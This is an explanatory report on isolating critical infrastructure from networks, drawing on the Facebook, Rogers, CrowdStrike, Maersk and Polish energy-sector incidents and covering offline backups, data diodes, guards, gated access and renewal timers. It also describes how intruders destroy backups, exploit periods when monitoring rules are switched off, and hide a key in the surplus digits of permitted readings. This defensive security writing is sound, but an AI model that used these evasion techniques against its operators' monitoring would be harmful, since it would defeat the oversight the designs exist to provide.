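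Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, wrote that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The owner of an air-gapped system makes the same tradeoff, but it is harder to accept for a water plant than for a social network, because six hours without control of the plant could cause flooding or a loss of pressure.

The outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lasted much longer. Early on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from some of the company's routers during an upgrade. The routers then flooded the core of the network with more data than it could process, and the core routers crashed within minutes. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million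 customers. Many of them could not reach the 911 emergency number.

The network Rogers used to manage its equipment remotely ran over the core that had failed. Staff also relied on Rogers for their phones, so the people fixing the network could hardly talk to each other. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites so that engineers there could make calls.

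Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half of the outage. At first, its engineers could not see the error logs from the crashed routers. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window and did not know which one to reverse, so they initially concentrated on the core routers instead of the routers flooding them. Xona Partners adds that the equipment makers, whose experts might have helped, were not actively involved in the early stages. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup links from other companies. In a July 2026 letter on the *General Information* page of the CRTC, the regulator, Rogers repeated that it had carried out all the measures Xona Partners recommended.

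The third outage came from CrowdStrike, whose security software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company distributed a faulty configuration file that made Windows machines crash. The Hacker News (2024), summarising the company's own analysis, reported a mismatch between inputs and a failure in the checks on new content. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines.

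CrowdStrike corrected the file 78 minutes after releasing it. Some machines received the correction when they restarted, but others crashed each time before they could. A technician had to go to each of these, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows security feature, the technician might also need that machine's recovery key, because the encryption that protects the disk from intruders also blocks repairs made without the key. Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, found that organisations that had not planned for this faced an expensive manual recovery.

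Recovery times after the CrowdStrike outage varied widely. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing services of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of the services whose downtime they measured, 58.1 per cent were back within six hours, and 7.8 per cent were out for more than 48 hours. The scans could not detect computers at nurses' stations, so the results are a better guide to the recovery of servers than of desktop computers.

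CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that, across all customers, more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, were online by 24 July. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) put the figure at about 99 per cent on 29 July, ten days after the crash. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair must have been higher than the share of all sensors still offline.

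### How far the comparison goes

The outages show some of the delays that an isolated site would also face. People had to travel, get through locked doors, work out what was wrong without their usual logs, and repair machines one at a time. At Rogers, diagnosis took longer than all the work that followed.

The Facebook and Rogers outages are poor evidence of how long an air-gapped site would be out of action. Both companies had organised their staff and tools around remote access, so losing it took them by surprise. The operators of a well-run isolated site expect to work without it, and should already have people in the building and logs they can read. In this respect, the outages probably make isolation look more harmful than it is.

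In other respects, these systems were easier to repair than an air-gapped one would be. All three incidents were accidents, so engineers could put a system back into service without first checking for tampering. They could also bring laptops and phones to the equipment. CrowdStrike's customers could read the repair instructions on its website, while a technician behind an air gap would need somebody to print them out.

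The CrowdStrike outage also partly supports the case for isolation. About 60 per cent of the devices at one American hospital group crashed that night, after a file that was in circulation for only 78 minutes. The plant that brings in updates every twelve weeks would almost certainly not have received the file, and if it had, the test on a spare machine would have caught it. The same delay also leaves a system exposed while it waits for a good update.

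### Prepared local staff

Defenders of air gaps can reply that much of the delay comes from poor preparation. The absence of a remote engineer should matter much less if trained people are already on site with spare parts and a procedure they have practised. Among the three outages, the best evidence for this comes from ECU Health, the North Carolina hospital group just mentioned. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe its recovery from the CrowdStrike update in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. They work at ECU Health, so the paper is partly an organisation's account of its own success.

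ECU Health runs nine hospitals and has about 14,500 computers and other devices for its staff. It counted 8,647 crashes on 19 July. Restarting fixed most of the machines, and ordinary staff could do this themselves once somebody told them to try it twice. Technicians had to repair 729 by hand. Assuming each repair took 15 minutes, the manual repairs would have taken about 182 hours of work, or seven hours for 26 people.

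ECU Health had a clinical informatics team of 26 people who normally help doctors and nurses with their computer systems and already knew the wards. They phoned every unit manager, looked for broken machines and put sticky notes on those that someone had already reported. Technicians and other computer staff worked alongside them. The hospitals stayed open, and most devices were working within 24 hours.

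The timeline shows that getting people to the machines took several hours:

| Local time | Event | Time since first crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1:30 am | Staff report the first crashes | 0 |
| 3:40 am | The computer department's on-call executive hears of the problem | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 4:45 am | An email tells the department that CrowdStrike's update is the cause | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 5:30 am | The command centre opens | 4 hours |
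| 6:58 am | The department's staff receive the first notice to go to their nearest hospital | 5 hours 28 minutes |
| 4:32 pm | Command centres at the smaller hospitals close | 15 hours 2 minutes |

Dennis and colleagues call the late alert to their leaders a missed opportunity. The same delay could have happened just as easily at an isolated site, because the staff were nearby but were told late. An air-gapped plant should test its phone list as often as it tests its backups.

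Drills helped at Facebook too. The company regularly ran "storm" exercises, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. When the backbone came back in 2021, the engineers knew that switching everything on at once could overload the electrical systems, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. They had practised restoring services gradually, and did so without another major failure. Rogers had learned a similar lesson from an outage in April 2021, and in 2022 it limited how quickly phones could rejoin its network to avoid overwhelming it.

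In both cases, preparation sped up the part of the recovery that the company had practised or been through before. Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone. Rogers had a business continuity team with annual training, but Xona Partners concluded from the missing backup links that the company had not thoroughly practised its disaster recovery plan. The spare parts Rogers most needed in the first hours were SIM cards, which cost almost nothing, but it had too few.

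Hands-on repair also creates security problems. By lunchtime on 19 July, ECU Health was warning staff that scammers might pose as computer technicians to get access to machines and files. Some of its real technicians were starting computers from USB drives to delete the faulty file, which secure sites train their staff to treat as suspicious. An isolated site needs a way to recognise genuine technicians in an emergency, and repair drives that it has prepared, checked and approved in advance.

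ECU Health also had help that an isolated site might lack, because CrowdStrike had found the fault and published instructions for fixing it. With those instructions, a few dozen people who knew the building could do a great deal. Rogers had plenty of capable engineers, but for 14 hours they did not know what to repair. Local staff and spare parts therefore work well for faults that somebody already understands, but less well for a fault that nobody has seen before.

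A site can prepare for unfamiliar faults by keeping a copy of its system outside the air gap, with the same equipment and settings but none of the secret data. When such a fault appears, staff describe it to the supplier by phone, and the supplier's engineers try to reproduce it on the copy. They can run as many tests as they like there, and the site has to carry in only the final repair. The copy is useful only if someone updates it every time the real system changes.

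## How isolation can help recovery

An intruder who takes over a connected system can often also reach the backups and repair tools its owner would need afterwards. Copies kept behind an air gap are much harder to reach, so isolating part of a system can make the whole system quicker to repair.

### Why intruders can reach connected backups

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A victim who can restore the files from a backup has much less reason to pay, so the criminals try to destroy the backups.

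On many corporate networks, servers called domain controllers check every user's password and permissions. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes how an intruder who takes over one can extract a scrambled form of every account's password. With a senior administrator's account, the intruder can then connect to every device visible on the network. If the backup server accepts that account, the intruder can log in and delete the backups.

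Intruders also use the tools that technicians use for repairs. Rye (2025), in *Isolated Recovery Environments*, cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that nearly half of ransomware intrusions involved legitimate remote management tools, which intruders used to switch off security controls and keep their access. Rye adds that ransomware groups now routinely attack backups, but does not give the share of attacks that reach them.

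Rye works for Mandiant, which sells advice on protecting backups, but there is independent evidence that attackers look for backups. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that a destructive program overwrote several types of file at a Polish manufacturer in December 2025, including .bak and .bkp, two common endings for backup files.

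### From copying to reconnecting

An offline backup is a copy of data that the live system cannot reach or alter, such as a tape in a locked cupboard. The tape is of limited use if every computer that could read it is infected. An isolated recovery environment adds clean computers on a separate network, where staff can check the copy and rebuild the system while investigators examine the old one.

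In the design Rye describes, data moves only from the live system to the isolated side. It arrives in a holding area, where staff treat it as hostile. They then disconnect the two sides, for example by removing the disc, although some sites use one-way hardware or a link that opens on a timer. The isolated side has its own accounts, passwords and encryption keys. Otherwise, an intruder with a stolen password could erase the older copies the next time the two sides connected.

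Next, staff compute the copy's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the expected value. This catches tampering in transit but not malware that was in the file from the start, so they also scan for malware and compare the copy with earlier ones that they know to be good. If a backup is suddenly much larger or smaller than last week's, staff should find out why. They then move the copies that pass into storage that nobody can overwrite.

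After an attack, staff rebuild the most important services first, including the servers that check passwords. They put each restored machine in a quarantine network, where it cannot exchange traffic with other machines. Administrators can work on it only through a direct console. If they find no trace of the intruder, they move it to a clean network with the other cleared machines.

The last step is to reconnect the rebuilt machines to the outside. Staff have to close the intruder's way in first, or the intruder may come back. Rye recommends practising the whole recovery regularly, such as every three months, because many organisations discover during their first exercise that their instructions are out of date or their backups are incomplete.

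### An example with weekly copies

The recovery point is the latest moment to which an owner can restore the data, and anything recorded after it is lost. Recovery time is the time from a failure or intrusion until the system works again. Copying the data more often reduces how much is lost but does not by itself make restoration faster.

Suppose a water company copies its records to a disc at the start of each Sunday, then locks the disc away. If a drive fails at a random moment, the company loses three and a half days of records on average and seven at worst. Now suppose ransomware encrypts everything at noon on a Friday, and investigators find that the intruder got in 16 days earlier, at noon on a Wednesday.

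| Copy | Age when the ransomware strikes | Was the intruder already inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent Sunday | 5½ days | Yes |
| One week earlier | 12½ days | Yes |
| Two weeks earlier | 19½ days | No |

If the company restores everything from the oldest of these discs, it loses 19½ days of records. It can reduce the loss to 5½ days by taking the programs and settings from the oldest disc and only the records, such as meter readings, from the newest. Records are easier to check because they should not contain anything that runs, though the intruder may have altered them. If the company had owned only two discs and reused them in turn, it would have no copy from before the intrusion.

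Suppose a company has to restore 20 terabytes of data after an intrusion and can copy 200 megabytes a second. Copying would take about 28 hours. Investigators also need two days to establish when the intruder got in, and staff need one day to install clean software and another to test the result. Done one after another, these tasks would take a little over five days. If the company has an isolated recovery environment, staff can install the software while the investigators work, which saves a day.

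Real intruders may stay much longer than 16 days. At a large Polish heat and power plant that attackers tried to wipe in December 2025, CERT Polska found suspicious activity dating back to between March and May, although it could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible throughout. If the plant made weekly copies, it would have needed to keep more than 40 to still have one from before March. Keeping weekly copies for two months and monthly copies for a year or more is a cheaper way to cover such a case.

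Offline backups do not protect against data theft. Some criminals steal data and threaten to publish it, which they can still do when the victim has a clean copy.

### Maersk and the server in Lagos

In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its Windows computers to NotPetya, destructive malware disguised as ransomware. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The attackers had tampered with an update to MEDoc, a tax program, and Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June. The malware lay dormant for several days. On 26 June an administrator logged in to the infected server, which allowed the malware to steal their credentials. The next day it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computers worldwide within about an hour.

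Maersk had backups, but it had lost much of what it needed to use them. Adam Banks, who led the response, later said that the company's storage network had escaped infection but the index to the backups was on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025). Banks also recalled that Microsoft could decrypt the computers one at a time, which was too slow to be practical. (Idaho National Laboratory cites researchers who thought decryption was not feasible at all.)

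The worst loss was the directory, the database of users, computers and permissions that domain controllers hold. Companies keep copies of it on several servers in case one fails. Maersk's copies were online, so NotPetya could destroy them together. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's head of security a year later, said the company had never thought this possible, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019).

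A power cut had taken Maersk's server in Lagos, Nigeria, offline before the malware could reach it. The local administrator removed the drive, which held an undamaged copy of the directory, and flew with it on the company's jet. Banks and Powell both place the server in Lagos, though a common version of the story, which appears in The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, places it in Ghana.

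Even with this copy, Maersk took nine days to restore the directory. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they cannot repair anything else until the directory works. Maersk had its global applications back after 13 days, then spent several weeks replacing 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Banks said the business took three months to come fully back online.

Banks and Powell differ on how much the Lagos copy mattered. Powell called it the only reason Maersk could recover, according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks estimated that it saved up to four weeks, which implies that Maersk could have recovered without it, but more slowly. Banks's account is probably more reliable, since he was in charge at the time.

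The recovery also relied heavily on outside connections. Maersk planned to send clean software to its offices on USB sticks, but the shops did not have enough of them, so it sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied them to USB sticks. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, and Maersk's employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. Maersk needed one copy that the malware could not reach and a great deal of outside help, which would have been much harder to use if its whole network had been permanently air-gapped.

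### Disconnecting a live system in an emergency

Emergency disconnection isolates the working system while a threat lasts, unlike an offline backup, which isolates a copy. The system stays connected the rest of the time, so suppliers can maintain it remotely.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets two goals for operators of critical infrastructure. They should be able to disconnect their vital operational technology from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. The Directorate does not explain why it chose three months.

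CISA launched an American initiative with the same name on 5 May 2026. The agency tells operators to plan for isolation lasting "weeks to months", according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It also tells them to assume that the internet, telephone services and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to their operational technology. The initiative is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) warns that it will be difficult to ignore after an incident.

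*CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the joint guidance of 28 July, adds a five-stage plan for an imaginary electricity company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops staff from reaching them remotely from its own premises. It then cuts all links between its other networks and its control networks, followed by the less important links to other operators' control systems, and finally every remaining link. It decides in advance which events will trigger each stage. The plan lets the company give up its riskiest connections early and keep the ones it needs most for as long as possible.

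### What a plant needs to run alone

The joint guidance tells operators to start by identifying the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver their critical service. They then identify the customers who matter most in a crisis, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set a target for what to deliver to them. A water company might promise a certain number of gallons a day. To run its vital systems alone, a plant needs its own version of many things that it usually shares with head office or buys in:

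- network equipment, servers and storage that no office system uses;
- a service that checks staff accounts and passwords, and another that issues certificates;
- a source of accurate time;
- tested offline backups, including the software and settings of every device;
- backup power that nobody can control from a less critical network;
- trained staff, spare parts, fuel and chemicals;
- a way for staff to contact each other, and a paper copy of the isolation plan.

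Certificates expire, clocks drift and licences lapse on any air-gapped system, but this may not cause problems for weeks. If a plant's certificates last a year and their expiry dates are evenly spread, a quarter of them will expire during three months of isolation. A clock that gains one second a day will be a minute and a half fast after those three months, enough to confuse anyone comparing the logs of two machines. TechInformed lists licensing as one of the hurdles for operators.

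Supplies also run out. A plant with 30 days of chlorine needs two more deliveries of the same size to last 90 days, and it may need them at the same time as every other water company. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals, equipment suppliers and incident responders in a crisis. It recommends checking that contracts give them priority, though this will help less if the supplier has promised its other customers the same.

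The Directorate also recommends disconnecting all vital systems together in a test, because testing only some may miss a dependency. Even a full test will miss slow failures if it lasts only a weekend. Staff can look for some of these by setting the clocks on a spare system forward three months and seeing what stops working.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They damaged the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and control each site, in many cases by loading corrupted software that made the controller restart endlessly. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but according to CERT Polska, the farms kept generating electricity.

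The farms therefore kept working without remote control, at least for a time. This is weak evidence that other plants could do the same for three months, because a wind turbine needs fewer deliveries and less attention than a water plant. The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, though CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

The attackers also tried to delay repairs. They reset some devices to factory settings, changed the passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses. The substations they attacked usually have no staff, so technicians who could not reach a device remotely would have had to travel to it.

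On the same morning, an attack stopped a steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers halted the plant's controllers and set passwords on them. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

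Staff started the recovery at about 7:30 am, but the attackers were active in the plant's network until about 10:10 am and might have stopped the controllers again. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, which investigators later needed. Disconnecting the plant from outside networks and copying the logs first would have been safer, though the outage would have lasted somewhat longer.

Cutting the plant's internet connection would not have removed the attackers, who had broken into a wind farm and reached the plant through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network's settings allowed any device on it to connect to any other, and one of the plant's controllers still had its default password. CERT Polska now recommends trusting such networks no more than the internet. In the five-stage plan for the imaginary electricity company, an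 important link to a grid operator might stay connected until the last stage, so stopping at stage three or four could leave this route open.

### Disconnecting too late and reconnecting

Emergency disconnection is most useful as a precaution. NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes, but Banks said in a talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine that shutting down the company's network took six to eight hours. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers had been exploring the network since 18 December. When the turbine stopped, staff initially assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake.

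Malware already inside a system may also be able to attack without a connection. The Australian Signals Directorate lists two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, one in 2016 that cut electricity to Kyiv and another in 2022 that used malware called Industroyer 2. The 2022 attackers used values specific to the substation they were targeting. Malware with such details built in may need no further instructions. The Directorate wants operators to be able to rebuild their systems as well as isolate them, partly because an attack may trigger after isolation has begun.

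Reconnecting is risky too. A plant cut off for three months may have missed three months of patches, so its defences are weakest just as outsiders can reach it again. Staff should bring in and test the patches before restoring any links, then restore the links one at a time and watch the traffic on each before opening the next.

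## Designs that keep a limited connection

An owner who wants outside help but cannot accept an ordinary network connection can allow some of the four flows across the boundary and block the others. For example, a water company might let its pump manufacturer read tank levels from another city without letting anyone there start or stop a pump.

*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* is official guidance on building such connections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) announced its release on 15 January 2026. The principles are goals to work towards, not minimum requirements.

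Before adding any connection, the owner should write down its purpose, the damage an attacker could do through it, and the senior person responsible for the risk. The NCSC also advises owners to consider whether the plant would come to depend on the connection. If a failure in a head-office computer can stop the pumps, the plant will be much harder to isolate in an emergency.

### Data diodes

In the simplest data diode, a fibre-optic cable runs from a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other, and no fibre runs back. The receiving side has no light source, so an attacker cannot reverse the flow by stealing a password or changing a setting, even with full control of the computers at both ends. A firewall rule can block traffic in one direction too, but somebody can change the rule, by mistake or on purpose.

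To protect a plant's machinery, its operator points the diode outwards, so data can leave but no data or commands can enter. The NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian, the database that records its readings, through a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer network. Office staff and suppliers then query only the copy.

With an outward diode, the pump manufacturer's engineer can see from another city that a pump is starting too late, which makes diagnosis much faster than it would be behind an air gap. But the engineer can't stop the pump, correct the setting or ask for a reading that the plant does not already send. Someone on site has to do these things, probably with the engineer on the phone.

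The engineer also has to trust the readings. If malware controls the computer that feeds the diode, it can send normal-looking figures while a tank drains, and the engineer cannot query the pump directly. One remedy is to feed the diode from several independent sensors, so that the malware has to falsify all their readings consistently.

An outward diode is a poor choice for a system that holds secrets, because malware can send stolen files through it as easily as the system sends tank-level readings. Armed forces often point the diode inwards instead, so that data and commands can enter a classified network but nothing can leave. Malware can still get in and destroy files. An outside engineer could send in a patch but would not learn whether it had worked. The diode's direction matters for the same reason in proposals to build AI data centres around diodes.

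The NCSC suggests using inward diodes to bring data that is hard to inspect, such as logs and recorded network traffic, into an isolated security monitoring system. It stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow, not that the incoming content is safe.

### Sending a file without acknowledgements

A computer sends a file over an ordinary network by splitting it into small pieces called packets. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends any that went missing. Acknowledgements cannot travel back through a diode, so the sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to make up for lost packets.

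Suppose a file consists of 10,000 packets, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing. The chance that they all arrive is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Sending every packet twice prevents most incomplete transfers, because the receiver lacks a packet only if both copies go missing.

Error correction achieves a similar result with much less data. For every ten packets, the sender computes an extra check packet, like writing down the sum of ten numbers. If one of the ten goes missing, the receiver can work it out from the other nine and the check packet. With two different check packets for every ten, the receiver can rebuild any two that are missing.

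| Method | Extra data | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Send everything twice | 100% | 99% |
| One check packet for every ten | 10% | 95% |
| Two check packets for every ten | 20% | 99.98% |

These figures assume that packets are lost independently. But a briefly overloaded receiver may drop hundreds in a row, including whole groups and their check packets. Senders can reduce this risk by spreading each group over a longer period or by sending more slowly.

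Sending extra data doesn't help if the receiver is switched off, and the sender will keep transmitting without detecting the problem. A plant can send a short signal every minute so that people outside notice when the signal stops. They will still need a phone call to find out whether the plant, the diode or their own receiver has failed.

The US Naval Research Laboratory built the Network Pump, which lets acknowledgements back across the boundary. It works with more kinds of software than a data diode does, but it is less certain to keep secrets in, because malware on both sides could send them out by varying the delay before each acknowledgement.

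### US rules for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to protect their computers from attacks, including those that would modify or destroy data or software, according to its original guide. A 2022 draft revision of that guide describes five levels of security, one inside another. Systems that matter for safety and security go in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. In the draft, the NRC prefers to enforce this with hardware, using a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. The NRC issued the revised guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in February 2023.

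The NRC's draft guidance presents data diodes as one acceptable way to meet the regulation. A plant could therefore propose another, although some accounts say that the NRC requires diodes. The draft also says that a diode alone is not enough, because an attacker can get around it through the supply chain, portable media, a wireless connection or physical access.

For the same reason, the draft counts an air-gapped machine, or one behind a one-way device, as indirectly connected if people carry data to it. Under the draft, plants should protect standalone systems as carefully as networked ones. Staff should trace every cable from a critical device to its other end, looking for connections missing from the plant's records. They may carry software updates in by hand if they check them for known malware and make sure nobody can alter them on the way. A nuclear plant with diodes therefore still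 needs something like the transfer desk of an air-gapped site.

The rules may become more flexible. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace some prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, which set a required result and let the plant choose how to achieve it. The NRC expects net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but that estimate covers changes as varied as drug testing and the storage of spent fuel, so it is weak evidence of what looser rules on network connections would save. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes another draft revision of the older guide.

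A separate NRC draft, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers plants that choose an alternative set of cybersecurity rules, which apply to other reactor technologies as well as large water-cooled reactors. Under the draft, plants may use diodes to limit traffic across the boundary around their most critical systems. The draft also allows for remote monitoring or even control of some functions where needed, but the plant must specify the conditions and show that remote access gives attackers no network path they could use at any stage of a damaging attack.

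This condition is hard to meet because a remote control link is itself a network path. The draft could turn out stricter or looser than the older approach, depending on what analysis the NRC accepts as proof. Under the draft, plants should also check whether a security monitoring centre would give attackers a way in, a sensible precaution with any outside observer.

### Guards that inspect each message

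A guard is a device that examines the content of every message and passes on only what its rules allow. The connection from one side ends at the guard, which extracts the content, checks it, and writes a new message for the other side. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s to control what left classified systems. One of these guards sent each outgoing email to a human reviewer.

Suppose a water company lets the manufacturer remotely change only the tank level at which a pump starts. The guard accepts only a number between two and four metres, digitally signed by the manufacturer. It rejects everything else, including any file that could contain malware. The NCSC recommends this "known good" approach over trying to recognise bad messages. If part of a message is encoded, the guard should decode it and check the contents too.

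A guard can allow all four flows, but each only in forms its owner has foreseen. This works well for routine adjustments but much less well for an unfamiliar fault, because the engineer may need to run a diagnostic program or replace the controller's software, and the guard will block both. An engineer could loosen the rules during an emergency, but if tired and working at night, may let through more than intended.

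A guard cannot block a harmful command that its rules permit. An attacker who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key could set the starting level to two metres just before firefighters need a full tank, and the guard would pass the command because two metres is within the permitted range. The controller should therefore have its own limits, such as a low-level alarm that no remote command can switch off.

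Malware inside the system can also hide secrets in permitted messages. Suppose the plant reports each tank level with two more digits than the sensor can measure. Malware can set those digits to any of 100 values, so each reading can carry about 6.6 bits, and 39 readings are enough to send a 256-bit encryption key. A guard can prevent this by rounding each figure to the sensor's real accuracy, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

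A guard has to read hostile messages, so a flaw in its software could let an attacker take it over with a badly formed message. The NCSC calls a combination of guards and similar controls a cross-domain solution, and says that hardware should at least check the structure of untrusted content before software handles it. A device that inspects encrypted messages has to decrypt them first, so an attacker who breaks into it can read everything that passes through.

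An owner could build a two-way link more simply from two diodes, one pointing each way, with software on the trusted side to process incoming data. The NCSC calls this an anti-pattern, meaning a design to avoid. Each diode still allows traffic in only one direction, but together they carry requests in and responses out like any other network, so the plant's safety depends on the software.

### Connections that open at set times

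All four flows run only while a weekly link is open, so a fixed schedule suits routine maintenance better than sudden faults.

The NCSC recommends just-in-time access instead, which means opening a connection when somebody needs it and closing it afterwards. If a supplier needs two three-hour sessions a month, the link is open for less than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who has stolen the supplier's password and tries it at a random moment will almost certainly find the link closed. Just-in-time access protects much less against malware on the supplier's laptop, which can wait for the next session.

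The NCSC advises plants to start every connection from the inside, so that no device there has to accept incoming connections from the internet. A remote engineer connects to a gateway in a buffer network, and the gateway relays the session to the equipment. Staff can monitor the session and end it. If a supplier reports a break-in, the plant can block that supplier without cutting off the others.

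The NCSC also prefers a single gateway for all suppliers over a separate entry point for each. A single gateway is easier to update and monitor, but a flaw in it puts every supplier's access at risk.

The most obvious failure is forgetting to close the link. An automatic cut-off helps, particularly if it operates a physical switch that malware on the network cannot reach. Plants should also watch their alarms during these sessions. The NCSC notes that staff may turn off some monitoring rules during maintenance to avoid false alarms, and an attacker who knows this has good reason to act then. Staff should confirm that the maintenance is genuine and turn the rules back on when it ends.

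Just-in-time access requires someone with the authority to open the link to be available at any hour. If that person has to log in through the network that has failed, they won't be able to open the link when the plant most needs it.

### Emergency access that needs two people

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, bypasses the usual security controls in an emergency. It normally opens all four flows, because nobody knows in advance what a rescue will require. The NCSC says it should be used only in emergencies. Any attempt to use it, successful or not, should set off the most serious alarm in the security centre.

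Requiring two people to open the system makes misuse harder, since a single dishonest or deceived employee cannot open it alone. This fits the NCSC's broader advice that no single person should have complete control of a critical function. However, if either person is unavailable, the other cannot open the system.

Suppose each keyholder can respond within 15 minutes nine times out of ten. If the plant has two keyholders and needs both, it can open the access within 15 minutes only 81 per cent of the time. If it appoints five and any two are enough, the figure rises to more than 99.9 per cent. Cryptographers can split a key into five parts so that any two rebuild it, while one part alone reveals nothing.

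Suppose each of the five has a 1 per cent chance of being bribed or tricked in a given year. The chance of misuse would be almost 5 per cent if any one of them could open the system alone, but only about 0.1 per cent if two had to agree.

Both calculations assume the keyholders are independent, which is optimistic. One convincing phone call about a fake emergency could fool two people as easily as one, especially if the second tends to approve whatever the first has approved. Keyholders may also become unreachable together, as could have happened at Rogers in 2022, when staff lost their phone service along with the network. It would be sensible to give them phone service from different companies and have each verify the emergency separately.

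The plant should also change the emergency passwords after every use. Otherwise, anyone who saw them during the rescue could come back later.

### Out-of-band management

Out-of-band management usually lets administrators use all four flows, often with more power than they have on the ordinary network. Many servers contain a small second computer for this purpose, called a baseboard management controller. It has its own network port and keeps running when the rest of the server is off. An administrator can use it to check temperatures, view the screen, restart the server or install a new operating system.

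The management path is useful only if it keeps working during the failures it is meant to repair. Facebook's management path failed alongside its backbone in 2021, and Rogers had run its management path over the core network that crashed. Suppose a company's ordinary network and management path each fail for ten hours a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 41 seconds a year on average, but if the management path runs over the ordinary network, both will be down for all ten hours.

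To be independent of the ordinary network, the management network needs its own cabling, its own power supply, its own service for checking passwords, and a connection from a different telecoms company. It also needs its own address directory, or a printed list of addresses. The best test is to disconnect the ordinary network on purpose and see whether engineers can still log in.

A path that can restart and rebuild every machine is attractive to attackers. If an intruder takes over a server's management controller, security software on the server generally won't detect what the intruder does there. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not clean the controller, which runs its own software. Owners have to patch that software separately and can easily forget to.

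A management network that connects several sites can also let an attacker move between them, as the grid operator's private mobile network did in the December 2025 attacks in Poland.

The NCSC advises limiting administration to dedicated workstations that are at least as trustworthy as the systems they control. An administrator who uses the same laptop for email and the management network gives an attacker a route from one to the other. For critical security controls and obsolete equipment, the NCSC says it may be better to allow changes only from a keyboard on site. This protects the equipment well, but a remote engineer can no longer repair it, so the owner again depends on local staff.

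### Renewal timers

A renewal timer stops a system unless fresh permission arrives before a deadline. People outside can therefore stop the system by withholding permission, even if an intruder has cut the cable or the people inside would ignore an order to stop. The other designs need a working connection at the moment someone wants to intervene.

The timer needs very little data to cross the boundary. The permission can be a short, digitally signed message, which a courier could deliver or a staff member could type in from a phone call. The timer lets people outside stop the system, but not observe or repair it.

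Suppose each permission lasts 30 days and the owner renews it on the last day. If people outside decide at a random moment to revoke it, the system keeps running for 15 days on average and 30 at worst. A shorter permission shortens this delay but requires more renewals, and each renewal can fail by accident.

If each of *n* renewals a year fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, 12 renewals a year give an 11 per cent chance of a false stop. Weekly renewal cuts the average wait to three and a half days but raises the chance of a false stop to about 41 per cent. To keep that chance at 11 per cent with weekly renewals, the owner would have to reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 430.

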